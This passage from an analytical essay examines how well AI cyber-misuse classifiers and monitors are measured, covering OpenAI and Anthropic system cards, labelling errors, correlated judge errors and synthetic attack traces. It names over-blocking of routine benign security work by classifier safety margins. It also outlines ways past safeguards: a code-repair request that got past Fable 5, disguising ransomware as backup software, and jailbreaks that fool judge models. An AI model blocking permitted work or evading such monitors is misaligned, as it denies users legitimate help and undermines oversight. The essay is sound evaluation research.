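### How the first stage limits the whole system

Suppose the topical classifier passes 90% of restricted prompts to the safety reasoner, which would catch 77.8% of them if it saw them all. Together, they catch between 67.8% and 77.8% of restricted prompts. The lower figure applies if the reasoner would have caught everything the classifier dropped, and the higher one if the classifier dropped only prompts the reasoner would have missed. If the two stages' misses are independent, they catch about 70%.

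Even this calculation assumes too much, because OpenAI set the 90% threshold for all cybersecurity content. Imagine 10,000 messages about cybersecurity, of which 200 are restricted. A topical classifier could miss all 200, along with 800 harmless ones, and still have 90% recall. That is an extreme case, and a request for ransomware is usually easy to recognise as cybersecurity. But an attacker who describes the same work as backup software might be more likely to get past the first stage than a student with an honest question.

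OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and responses that represent production traffic, using what it calls synthetic labels for whether each was about cybersecurity. If the classifier and whatever produced the labels both mistook disguised ransomware for backup software, the test would count the classifier's mistake as a correct decision. The useful figure would be the classifier's recall on restricted content alone, with labels from experts who had read the material.

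### The policy-coverage exercise

OpenAI also asked human testers to find prompts and responses that broke the cyber policy but that the safety reasoner had failed to block. The testers filed 279 reports over 2,151 hours. A report counted as a real miss only if two expert labellers agreed, and 132 reports (47%) met that standard.

That 47% is the share of reports that the experts upheld, not the share of restricted content that the reasoner misses. Calculating the miss rate would require the total number of restricted items that the testers tried, including those that the reasoner blocked. The miss rate would be 50% if they tried 264 items and 1% if they tried 13,200.

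The time testers spent is a little more informative. They averaged about 16 hours per confirmed miss, and OpenAI took its red-teaming results as evidence that getting past the reasoner requires a lot of effort, though it also concluded that the reasoner needed further hardening. However, the average could reflect a long search followed by a dozen quick variations on the same successful idea, and an attacker who already knew the idea would not need the search.

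Of the 147 reports that failed, some presumably described content that the policy allows, since testers looking for misses have a reason to submit doubtful cases. The two experts may have disagreed on others, which the rule counts as no miss. If each expert independently recognised 90% of the real misses, both would recognise only 81%, and the rule would reject the other 19%. Requiring two votes makes each confirmed miss more credible, but it also makes 132 a conservative count of the real misses among the reports.

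The testers looked only for restricted content that got through, so the exercise provides no evidence about false positives. Its labels are also useful only for a limited time. OpenAI changed the reasoner's configuration several times during testing and later revised the policy behind the labels. It planned to use the examples as a test set and to patch the gaps they revealed. After such a patch, a high score on these 132 misses would mainly show that the patch worked on them.

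### Monitor figures from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's later system cards include less information than the GPT-5.3-Codex card about how often the monitor is wrong. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card describes the same two stages without giving their recall or precision. OpenAI added restrictions on large-scale vulnerability research by agents and on chaining exploits together for GPT-5.5, but that card also omits both figures.

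Both cards include cyber safety scores, but these measure how often the model's own answers comply with policy and are not results from the monitor. The scores are also hard to compare between cards. On production data, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.978 in its own card and 0.964 in the GPT-5.5 card, presumably because the test or the policy had changed.

Recall figures returned with GPT-5.6. OpenAI published one set when it released the models as a limited preview and another in July 2026. Both are for the whole system rather than the safety reasoner alone:

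| Cybersecurity material | Recall, preview | Recall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Responses | 81.0% | 79.8% |

OpenAI did not publish precision with the preview figures or in the July version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The differences between the two columns are too small to interpret without the number of test cases. With 500 restricted cases, for example, the margin of error on 80.6% would be about ±3.5 percentage points.

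Recall for biology, measured the same way, was 94.8% overall in July. The 14-point gap suggests that restricted cyber content is harder to recognise, although the two test sets may simply differ in difficulty.

The card doesn't define "overall", but the overall figure may count an exchange as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. If so, checking prompts adds less than one point to the 79.8% for responses alone. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they would have caught about 95%. They therefore seem to miss largely the same exchanges, so a second check by a similar monitor would add little protection.

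The 88.8% figure for GPT-5.3-Codex describes the reasoner alone, while the 79.8% figure for GPT-5.6 describes the whole system on a different test set and under a revised policy, so the lower figure doesn't show that the monitor got worse at checking responses. According to the July card, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Without a precision figure, readers can't tell how much of the increase was legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged the friction for benign users and let them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

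For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI evaluated the whole system on the same mix of production cases, investigators' cases and synthetic cases that it used for GPT-5.6. This mix covers more than the GPT-5.3-Codex test did, but separate recall figures for each source would be more useful than a single figure.

Subject experts and OpenAI employees "validated" these examples, which may be a weaker check than independent labelling. Someone asked to confirm that an example is restricted will probably disagree less often than someone who labels it without seeing an earlier label.

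According to the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, the reasoning monitor performed comparably to the one for GPT-5.5. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from this comparison because the GPT-5.5 card includes no recall or precision figures for its monitor.

### Reviewers miss more when targets are rare

Experts who label an enriched test set often see restricted content, but reviewers who read ordinary traffic may go for days without seeing any. Research on visual search suggests that this makes them worse at finding it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

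Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

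Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect with cyberattacks in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant in the 1% group saw only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size. Sawyer and Hancock pointed out that the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the worse people become at spotting the rest.

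None of these experiments involved experts reading conversations with an AI model. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a transcript may be less prone to this error than someone who glances at an image, so the percentages should not be applied to transcript review. The direction of the error still matters when a company estimates recall, because restricted content is much rarer among unflagged cases than among flagged ones.

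Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 100 restricted conversations, so its true recall is 60%. Reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged restricted conversations but only 70% of the unflagged ones. They find 54 and 28, and estimate recall as 54/82, or 66%.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people searching for rare targets become more reluctant to say yes, rather than less able to tell targets from non-targets. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare. A company could give its reviewers the same kind of practice. It could also mix known restricted cases into their queue to measure how many they miss.

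### Models as labellers

A model can label a million conversations, which no team of experts could do. If it reads each one in a fresh session, it also has no information about how rare restricted content has been that day, so it should avoid the problem that this rarity causes for human reviewers. OpenAI already uses models for this kind of work. In a separate search for jailbreaks that would work across many requests, GPT-5.2 Thinking graded the submissions. In the policy-coverage exercise, by contrast, two human experts had to agree on each miss.

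Rare behaviour is also hard for models to label, because low base rates are a problem for any classifier. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It warned that these labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. One estimate was that 8.6 in 100,000 replies would be labelled as breaking the harassment policy. If the labeller wrongly marked 5 harmless replies in 100,000, false positives would make up more than half of that estimate.

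Model labellers can also be easy to mislead. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested widely used safety judges, which are models that decide whether an answer is harmful. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks on the text made some judges rate every harmful answer as safe. A jailbreak that deceives a classifier might therefore also deceive the model that labels the classifier's test set.

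This is the most serious problem with using models to test other models. Suppose a test contains 100 restricted prompts. The classifier misses 20 of them, and so does the model that supplies the labels. What the tester measures depends on how far those misses overlap:

| Prompts missed by both | Restricted according to the labels | Of these, caught by the classifier | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
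| 4 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 15 | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 100% |

True recall is 80% in every row. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of 4. With complete overlap, the classifier appears perfect because the labels contain the same mistakes it makes.

Recent evidence suggests that different models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger, more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

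These studies did not test cyber misuse classifiers, so they don't show how large the overlap would be for such classifiers. OpenAI's safety reasoner is itself a language model that applies a written policy, so a second language model with the same policy seems likely to make some of the same mistakes. Using a labeller from another company may help less than hoped.

Some labels can be checked without trusting a model's opinion. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in the software that runs code on web pages. Its automatic grader tries each submission on vulnerable and repaired versions of the program. For the Astra card, OpenAI found that this grader could not reliably identify which flaw a submission had used, so it added an AI agent that can repair the suspected flaw and check whether the submission stops working. A similar check could show that code in a flagged conversation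 is a working exploit, but not whether the user had permission to run it.

For most conversations, no such check exists, and experts have to examine some of the model's labels. They need to review cases where the labelling model and the classifier disagree, and also a large random sample of cases where the two agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would save time but miss every mistake the two share. If both models label 10,000 conversations permissible, and experts find nothing restricted in a random sample of 300, about 100 of the 10,000 could still be restricted. Restricted content would be very rare in that sample, so testers would also need to mix in some conversations known to be restricted to check that the experts still notice them.

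## When the same request may be an attack or legitimate work

A penetration tester and an intruder can send an AI model identical requests to check a login page for flaws and write code that exploits them. The tester has the site owner's permission, but the contract that proves it is outside the conversation, where neither the classifier nor an expert labelling the conversation can see it. An expert can therefore understand the whole transcript and still not know whether it shows a crime.

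Users can say they have permission to test a system, but so can intruders. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. An agent that refuses to test any live system is useless to many security professionals, while one that takes users at their word will also help intruders.

The text of a request may not even identify the target. A user can set up a computer so that the address of a famous website leads to a harmless test copy, or so that an address that normally means "this computer" forwards traffic to someone else's server. Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect the target before deciding, for example by checking its security certificate and the content of its pages. Labellers could also use the results to learn which system the user wanted to attack, but not whether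 its owner had agreed.

### Labels based on content, intent or outcome

One response is to label only what the request would accomplish, regardless of permission, because a rule that depends on stated purpose favours whoever has the better cover story. Irregular, an AI security company, has made the most detailed case for this approach. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two requests to use a set of cloud credentials to find and download files that probably contain passwords, then delete the logs. The requests differed only in their introductory wording, yet three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

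Linder and colleagues had experts write and label prompts while ignoring stated intent. Whenever two similar prompts seemed to deserve different answers, the team revised its definitions to separate them. It ended up with five properties:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- Offensive risk is the harm to expect if the user means to attack.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the model's response.
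- Defensive benefit is how much the response could improve someone's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often such a request comes up in honest work.

A company then writes a rule based on the ratings. The paper's strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

These ratings can distinguish requests that a list of attack techniques groups together. Two of the prompts are about how to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in one category. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium-risk and uncommon.

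Content labels still depend on judgement. Linder and colleagues' experts disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows file that stores account information takes an apprentice's skill or an experienced practitioner's. Their estimates of legitimate frequency were especially subjective because they relied on what they had seen at their own workplaces. These estimates also bring intent back into the labels, since the framework treats an unusual request as a weak sign of malice.

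Labelling prompts one at a time also misses attacks split into harmless-looking pieces. Irregular accepts in *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the research, that its rules need system-level controls alongside them. Content labels also treat authorised testers and intruders alike by design. Linder and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by giving verified professionals wider access.

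Intent labels distinguish attacks from legitimate work, and a company needs that distinction before it bans anyone. But a labeller who has only the transcript must infer intent from the user's explanation and choice of target, so a good cover story can mislead the labeller as well as the classifier.

Outcome labels record whether harm occurred, which avoids guesswork about motives. But a successful block prevents the harm that would have proved it right. If a company blocks an attacker and an innocent developer, it records no harm in either case. Under a strict outcome label, a classifier that stopped every attack would therefore have a precision of zero.

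Content is therefore the most practical basis for scoring a classifier that judges single requests, as long as nobody reads the result as the share of users who are attackers. Intent labels suit decisions about accounts better, where investigators can look for evidence outside the conversation. Outcomes are most useful for finding misses, because the safeguards did not stop an attack that caused harm.

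### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5 has four categories, and OpenAI's taxonomy has three. Both are mainly content rules, with some exceptions for context.

| Company and category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: low-risk dual use | Educational or ordinary security work | Allow |
| OpenAI: high-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning | Restrict, with wider access for verified users |
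| OpenAI: harmful actions | Credential theft, working malware | Refuse |
| Anthropic: benign use | Debugging, patching, incident response | Allow |
| Anthropic: low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Anthropic: high-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block on Fable 5 |
| Anthropic: prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |

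Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes classify the same activity differently. Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering (taking malicious software apart to see how it works) as a benign use, while OpenAI lists it among the uses its trusted access programme supports. OpenAI's programme also covers testing whether an attack can avoid detection, but Anthropic prohibits evasion techniques on Fable 5, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use them. A test set labelled under one company's policy would therefore give misleading error rates for the other's classifier.

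Labels can also go out of date even when the text doesn't change. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but regards finding the rest as low-risk. Once a competitor releases a better model, some high-risk requests become low-risk. A company that reuses an old test set would need experts to relabel those cases, or it would penalise the classifier for following the current policy.

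### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

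In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the results show that the classifiers stop open requests for attacks, but not how well they handle disguised ones.

Anthropic also said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every topic and does not separate correct blocks from mistakes, but it can still put a limit on precision. If one session in 10,000 involved an attacker and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, then at most 0.2% of the sessions with a block involved an attacker.

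Many of the mistakes were deliberate, because Anthropic had widened the "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its classifiers block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin helps catch more harmful requests and also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifiers unlocks only low-risk help. Anthropic expected the wider margin to frustrate users.

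*Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including one to read a blog post. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports that Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, thought the filters were reacting to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8.

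Complaints like these cannot give an error rate, because nobody counted the similar requests that went through, but they are better evidence of which kinds of mistake occur. Anthropic lists incident response and news about cyber activity among benign uses, so the blocks that Lee and Palmiotti described appear to be false positives under the company's own categories.

Within days, the US government was worried about the opposite problem, because Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

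Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to examine the findings. According to Fortune (2026), the technique amounted to a simple request to repair code. Repairing a flaw requires finding it first, so either an ordinary programmer or an attacker could have sent that request. Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In a post on the company's site, Moussouris called on the government to lift the controls and restore defenders' access.

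In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By 4 July, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (Antipov, 2026) was reporting complaints that the updated model blocked programmers' requests when there was no real threat.

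The 99% figure is recall for one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how many attacks of other kinds the classifier would catch. Anthropic itself considers this technique routine defence. If requests were labelled by intent, most blocks of it would probably be false positives, and the company would have raised recall while also raising the false positive rate.

Anthropic did not publish how many more benign requests the new classifier flagged. Even a small increase would affect many people, because coding is a common use of the model. If the false positive rate rose by 0.2 percentage points on a service with ten million coding requests a day, the classifier would block 20,000 more benign requests daily.

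Anthropic later relaxed the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of the next version, Fable 5.1, could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Such a drop could come from fewer false positives, more missed attacks or both. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still told users to expect high rates of switching on cybersecurity tasks, and it did not list cybersecurity among the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

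### What outside tests of Fable 5 measured

Several outside groups measured how often Fable 5 blocked their questions, but most of their figures combine cybersecurity with other subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a high refusal rate on biology and cyber questions, without separate numbers for each. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a review of such tests, reports that Vals AI found a rate of nearly 100% on these two subjects.

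That review covers two other evaluations. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. The model flagged science questions with a message that referred to "cybersecurity or biology", so testers could not tell from the messages which subject had caused a block.

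Two tests give a separate result for computer security. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. Every block was in biology, chemistry, medicine or virology. Fable 5 blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, so the overall 36% does not measure false positives in cybersecurity. With only 15 questions, the true rate for questions of this kind could be as high as 18%. The questions also tested textbook knowledge and involved no security work.

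Endor Labs, a software security company, ran a larger test and reported no safety refusals in 200 coding tasks that involved real vulnerabilities (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). By the rule of three, the refusal rate on such tasks is probably below 1.5%. But Haynes (2026), also of Endor Labs, explained that the company never tells the agent that a vulnerability exists. The tasks may therefore have looked like ordinary programming to a classifier. Compagna also published these results in June, before Anthropic retrained the classifier in a way that affected routine coding.

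These results are compatible with the complaints, because Fable 5 could answer textbook questions and edit insecure code and still block an analyst who asked for help with an intrusion. To measure such blocking, a tester would need several hundred realistic requests from each of Anthropic's benign categories, with separate results for each category. The tester would also have to repeat the test after every update, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model.

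### Whether a block inside the margin is an error

Anthropic has defined a false positive in two ways. In summer 2026, the term included benign prompts that the safety margin blocked. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". It said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities, and it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Under the September definition, false positives could fall even if the number of blocked benign requests stayed the same.

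To see how much the definition matters, suppose a company reviews 1,000 flagged requests and somehow learns who sent each one:

| Type of request | Flags | Sent by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, outside the margin | 100 | 0 |
| Inside the margin | 500 | 5 |
| High-risk dual use | 350 | 15 |
| Prohibited | 50 | 10 |

Its precision could be any of the following:

| A flag is correct if | Correct flags | Precision |
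|---|---|---|
| The company meant to block the request | 900 | 90% |
| The content is high-risk or prohibited | 400 | 40% |
| The user is an attacker | 30 | 3% |

All three figures are accurate, but they measure different things. An engineer checking whether the classifier follows its instructions would use the 90% figure, while a manager deciding whether to ban users automatically would need the 3% figure.

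There is a good argument that blocks inside the margin are not mistakes. If a request has a small chance of contributing to a very damaging attack, blocking it may be sensible even though the user is probably honest. The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful, which random false positives would not do.

However, that argument is about whether the decision was worthwhile. The classifier still flagged a request that was not misuse, and the honest user lost access to the better model. If companies could exclude such cases from their false positives, they could improve their published precision by declaring a wider margin. In the example above, a company that added the remaining 100 benign requests to its margin would reach 100% precision without changing any decisions. It would be better to count blocks inside the margin as false positives and also publish their number separately, so readers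 can judge whether the extra protection is worth it.

### How wrong labels distort recall and precision

Even with a clear definition, labellers will get some cases wrong. When attacks are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort an estimate of recall. Labellers' accuracy has two parts: sensitivity, the share of malicious accounts they label malicious, and specificity, the share of benign accounts they label benign.

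Take the hypothetical service with 100 malicious accounts in a million, whose classifier has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Suppose labellers with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity review a random sample, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Scaled up to the full million accounts, the expected results are:

| Accounts | Number | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 80 | 76 |
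| Malicious, not flagged | 20 | 19 |
| Benign, flagged | 1,000 | 10 |
| Benign, not flagged | 998,900 | 9,989 |

The labellers mark 10,094 accounts as malicious, and the classifier flagged only 86 of them. Its recall appears to be 86/10,094, or 0.9%, although it catches 80% of attackers. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 9,989 innocent accounts in the last row, which the test counts as attackers that the classifier missed.

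Precision hardly changes. The labellers mark 86 of the 1,080 flagged accounts as malicious, so measured precision is 8.0% instead of the true 7.4%. Wrong labels are much less likely to outnumber the real cases among flagged accounts because about 7% of them are malicious, compared with 0.01% of all accounts.

Labellers would need very high specificity to keep the apparent recall close to 80%. At 99.999%, they would wrongly label only ten innocent accounts in a million, and recall would appear to be about 72%. Labellers who have only a transcript of dual-use work are unlikely to be that accurate.

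These results depend on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. In practice, a penetration tester's account may mislead both the classifier and the labeller, because both see the same suspicious text and neither sees the contract. In the most extreme case, the labellers wrongly accept every one of the classifier's 1,000 false flags, and the five attackers they miss are all attackers that the classifier missed too:

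| Labellers' specificity | Errors | Apparent recall | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Unrelated | 0.9% | 8.0% |
| 99% | Shared as far as possible | 10.7% | 100% |
| 99.9% | Unrelated | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| 99.9% | Shared as far as possible | 98.6% | 100% |

True recall is 80% and true precision about 7% in every row. Errors that the labellers share with the classifier raise measured recall, in the last row to well above the true value. The labellers in that row are more accurate than those in the first, but by their labels a classifier with 1,000 false flags looks almost perfect. Telling whether measured recall is too high or too low therefore requires knowing both how accurate the labellers are and how much their mistakes overlap with the classifier's.

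### Correcting for wrong labels

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen gave a simple correction in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). Write p for the share of cases labelled malicious, b for the true base rate, and Se and Sp for the labellers' sensitivity and specificity. The labelled cases consist of malicious cases that the labellers recognised and benign cases that they got wrong:

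p = Se × b + (1 − Sp) × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives:

b = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the hypothetical service, p is 1.0094%. The formula gives (0.010094 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0001, or 100 malicious accounts in a million. Applying the formula separately to flagged and unflagged accounts gives 80 and 20 malicious accounts, so the corrected recall is 80%.

The correction works here because the labellers' error rates are known exactly. If a company believed specificity was 99% when it was really 98.9%, the formula would give about 1,160 malicious accounts instead of 100. If specificity were really 99.1%, the estimate would be about −960. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would need to test its labellers on about 38,000 accounts it already knew were benign, and even that precision would not be enough.

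Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if labellers reviewed all one million accounts and the company knew their error rates perfectly, the number of innocent accounts they mislabelled as malicious would still vary. The corrected count of malicious accounts would have a 95% margin of error of about 200 either way, when the true number is only 100.

Correcting recall also requires the labellers to be equally accurate on flagged and unflagged accounts. They probably are not, because benign accounts that get flagged often look more like attacks. If the labellers' specificity on flagged accounts were only 95%, they would mark about 126 flagged accounts as malicious. A correction that assumed 99% specificity would reduce this to about 123, still far above the true 80. The method is therefore more useful for estimating precision among flagged accounts than recall across the whole service, but only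 if the company measures its labellers' errors on flagged cases.

Latent class models treat the true status of each account as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests, so the labellers' error rates need not be known in advance. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter showed how to do this with two tests and two populations.

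For a cyber misuse classifier, the two tests could be the classifier and a human labeller, and the two populations could be new accounts and long-standing business accounts. In each population, the classifier and labeller can both label a request malicious, both label it benign, or disagree in either direction. The shares of requests with these four outcomes add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, six in total. That is enough for the model to solve for its six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate in each population.

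This works only if the base rates differ between the two populations, both tests do better than chance, and each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. The two tests' errors must also be independent among cases with the same true status.

Dual-use work could violate the last two assumptions. Business accounts probably include more security professionals, so both tests would have lower specificity there. And if penetration testing misleads both the classifier and the labeller, the model will count their agreement as evidence that the user is an attacker. In the last row of the table on shared errors, it would probably estimate high accuracy for both tests and about 1,100 malicious accounts, but these would be the accounts that look like attackers, whether or not they are.

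The data may not reveal whether labellers share errors. Albert and Dodd warned in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* (2004) that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same results almost equally well while giving different error rates. Adding a third labeller who reads the same transcript would not help much. A test based on different evidence, such as who the user is and what systems they own, would be more likely to produce errors unrelated to the labellers'.

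### Verified access as evidence of authorisation

Verification programmes supply some of that evidence. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which it expanded in October, security professionals can apply for fewer classifier blocks. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Individuals can get only the Defense Access level, but organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

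Knowing who sent a request can help a labeller. A request for exploit code is less suspicious from a security company that Anthropic has checked than from an anonymous account created that morning. Verified accounts could also supply hard negatives, because their owners do legitimate work that looks like an attack. A company could run its ordinary classifier on their traffic without blocking anything, and treat every flag as a false positive.

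Some verified accounts will be misused, and this distorts the measured false positive rate more when the true rate is low. Suppose 1% of verified accounts are malicious and the classifier flags 80% of those. If it also flags 10% of the legitimate accounts, a company that counts every verified account as legitimate would measure a rate of 10.7%, which is close to the true one. But if the true rate were 0.1%, the company would measure 0.9%, nine times too high. Verified accounts are therefore useful for finding large false positive problems among professionals, but they cannot establish the very low rates that a classifier needs across a whole service.

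Verification also does not prove that a user has permission to attack a particular system. A real security company can test the wrong server, an employee can misuse the company's account, and a thief can steal the login. Anthropic therefore keeps its usage policy in force for verified users, generally requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, and can withdraw access. OpenAI also forbids members of its programme from exceeding their authorisation. A signed list of the systems a user may test would be stronger evidence for a label about intent than a verified identity, provided someone checked that the target in the transcript was on the list.

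Anthropic allows verified users to work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, unless it separately approves services for customers. This gives labellers something more specific to check, because a verified user who targets someone else's server without that approval has broken the rule. But the server's owner may have hired the user to do this, so the label would show that the user broke the programme's rules, not that an attack took place.

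A lack of verification is even weaker evidence. Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in exchange for rewards, must apply as individuals and so cannot get Red Team Access. Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of the country they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Many honest professionals will therefore be unverified. If labellers treated every unverified penetration tester as an attacker, they would count the classifier's false positives on honest testers as correct detections.

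## Synthetic attack traces

Testers who write an attack trace know what its user intends because they invented that user. They can also produce thousands of traces, including attacks nobody has yet tried on the live service. But recall on these traces is only useful if the traces resemble real attacks, and someone has to check that each trace still contains the attack its label describes.

### How testers make and label traces

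Experts can write traces by hand. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The team divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote two prompts for each. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. The team was measuring how much help AI models would give, but the same method could produce test cases for a classifier.

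Each sequence has two versions that ask for the same information. One states a criminal purpose, and the other gives an innocent reason, such as research for a security presentation. The models helped more with the innocent version, which is probably closer to what a careful criminal would write. But its label is harder to defend, because someone really preparing a presentation could send the same twelve prompts. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the imaginary criminal never rephrases a request after a refusal, as a real one might.

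AI models can write traces much faster than experts can. A tester describes an attack and asks the model for a conversation that carries it out, or supplies an existing attack and asks for new versions. The label comes from the tester's instructions, so it is wrong if the model leaves out the harmful part.

Traces from one model may also be too similar. Suppose a model writes 20 versions of each of 50 attack scripts. A classifier that misses one version of a script will probably miss others. With m versions per script and a correlation of ρ between results for the same script, n traces provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 traces are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. For a measured recall of 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points instead of the 2.5 expected from 1,000 independent traces.

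Testers can also splice a harmful request into a long benign text, such as a codebase. They know where the request is, so they can label that passage as well as the whole trace. However, the surrounding text can change whether the request is harmful. A request to break into a server may be legitimate if the same files include the owner's permission to test it.

Semi-synthetic traces start from real sessions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built simulated environments for AI agents from production sessions related to cybersecurity, and it considers these much more realistic than its earlier, fully synthetic ones. OpenAI used the environments to test Astra's own behaviour, not the misuse monitor. But a tester could give an agent a harmful goal in one of them, record what the agent does and run a classifier on the recording.

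The label would then depend on both the goal and the agent's actions. An agent told to steal a password file might refuse, or try and fail. Testers should decide beforehand whether a failed attempt counts as misuse, or measured recall will change with the agent's skill. Choosing sessions related to cybersecurity also limits coverage, because attacks that nobody recognised as related to cybersecurity can't serve as starting points.

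### When rewriting removes the attack

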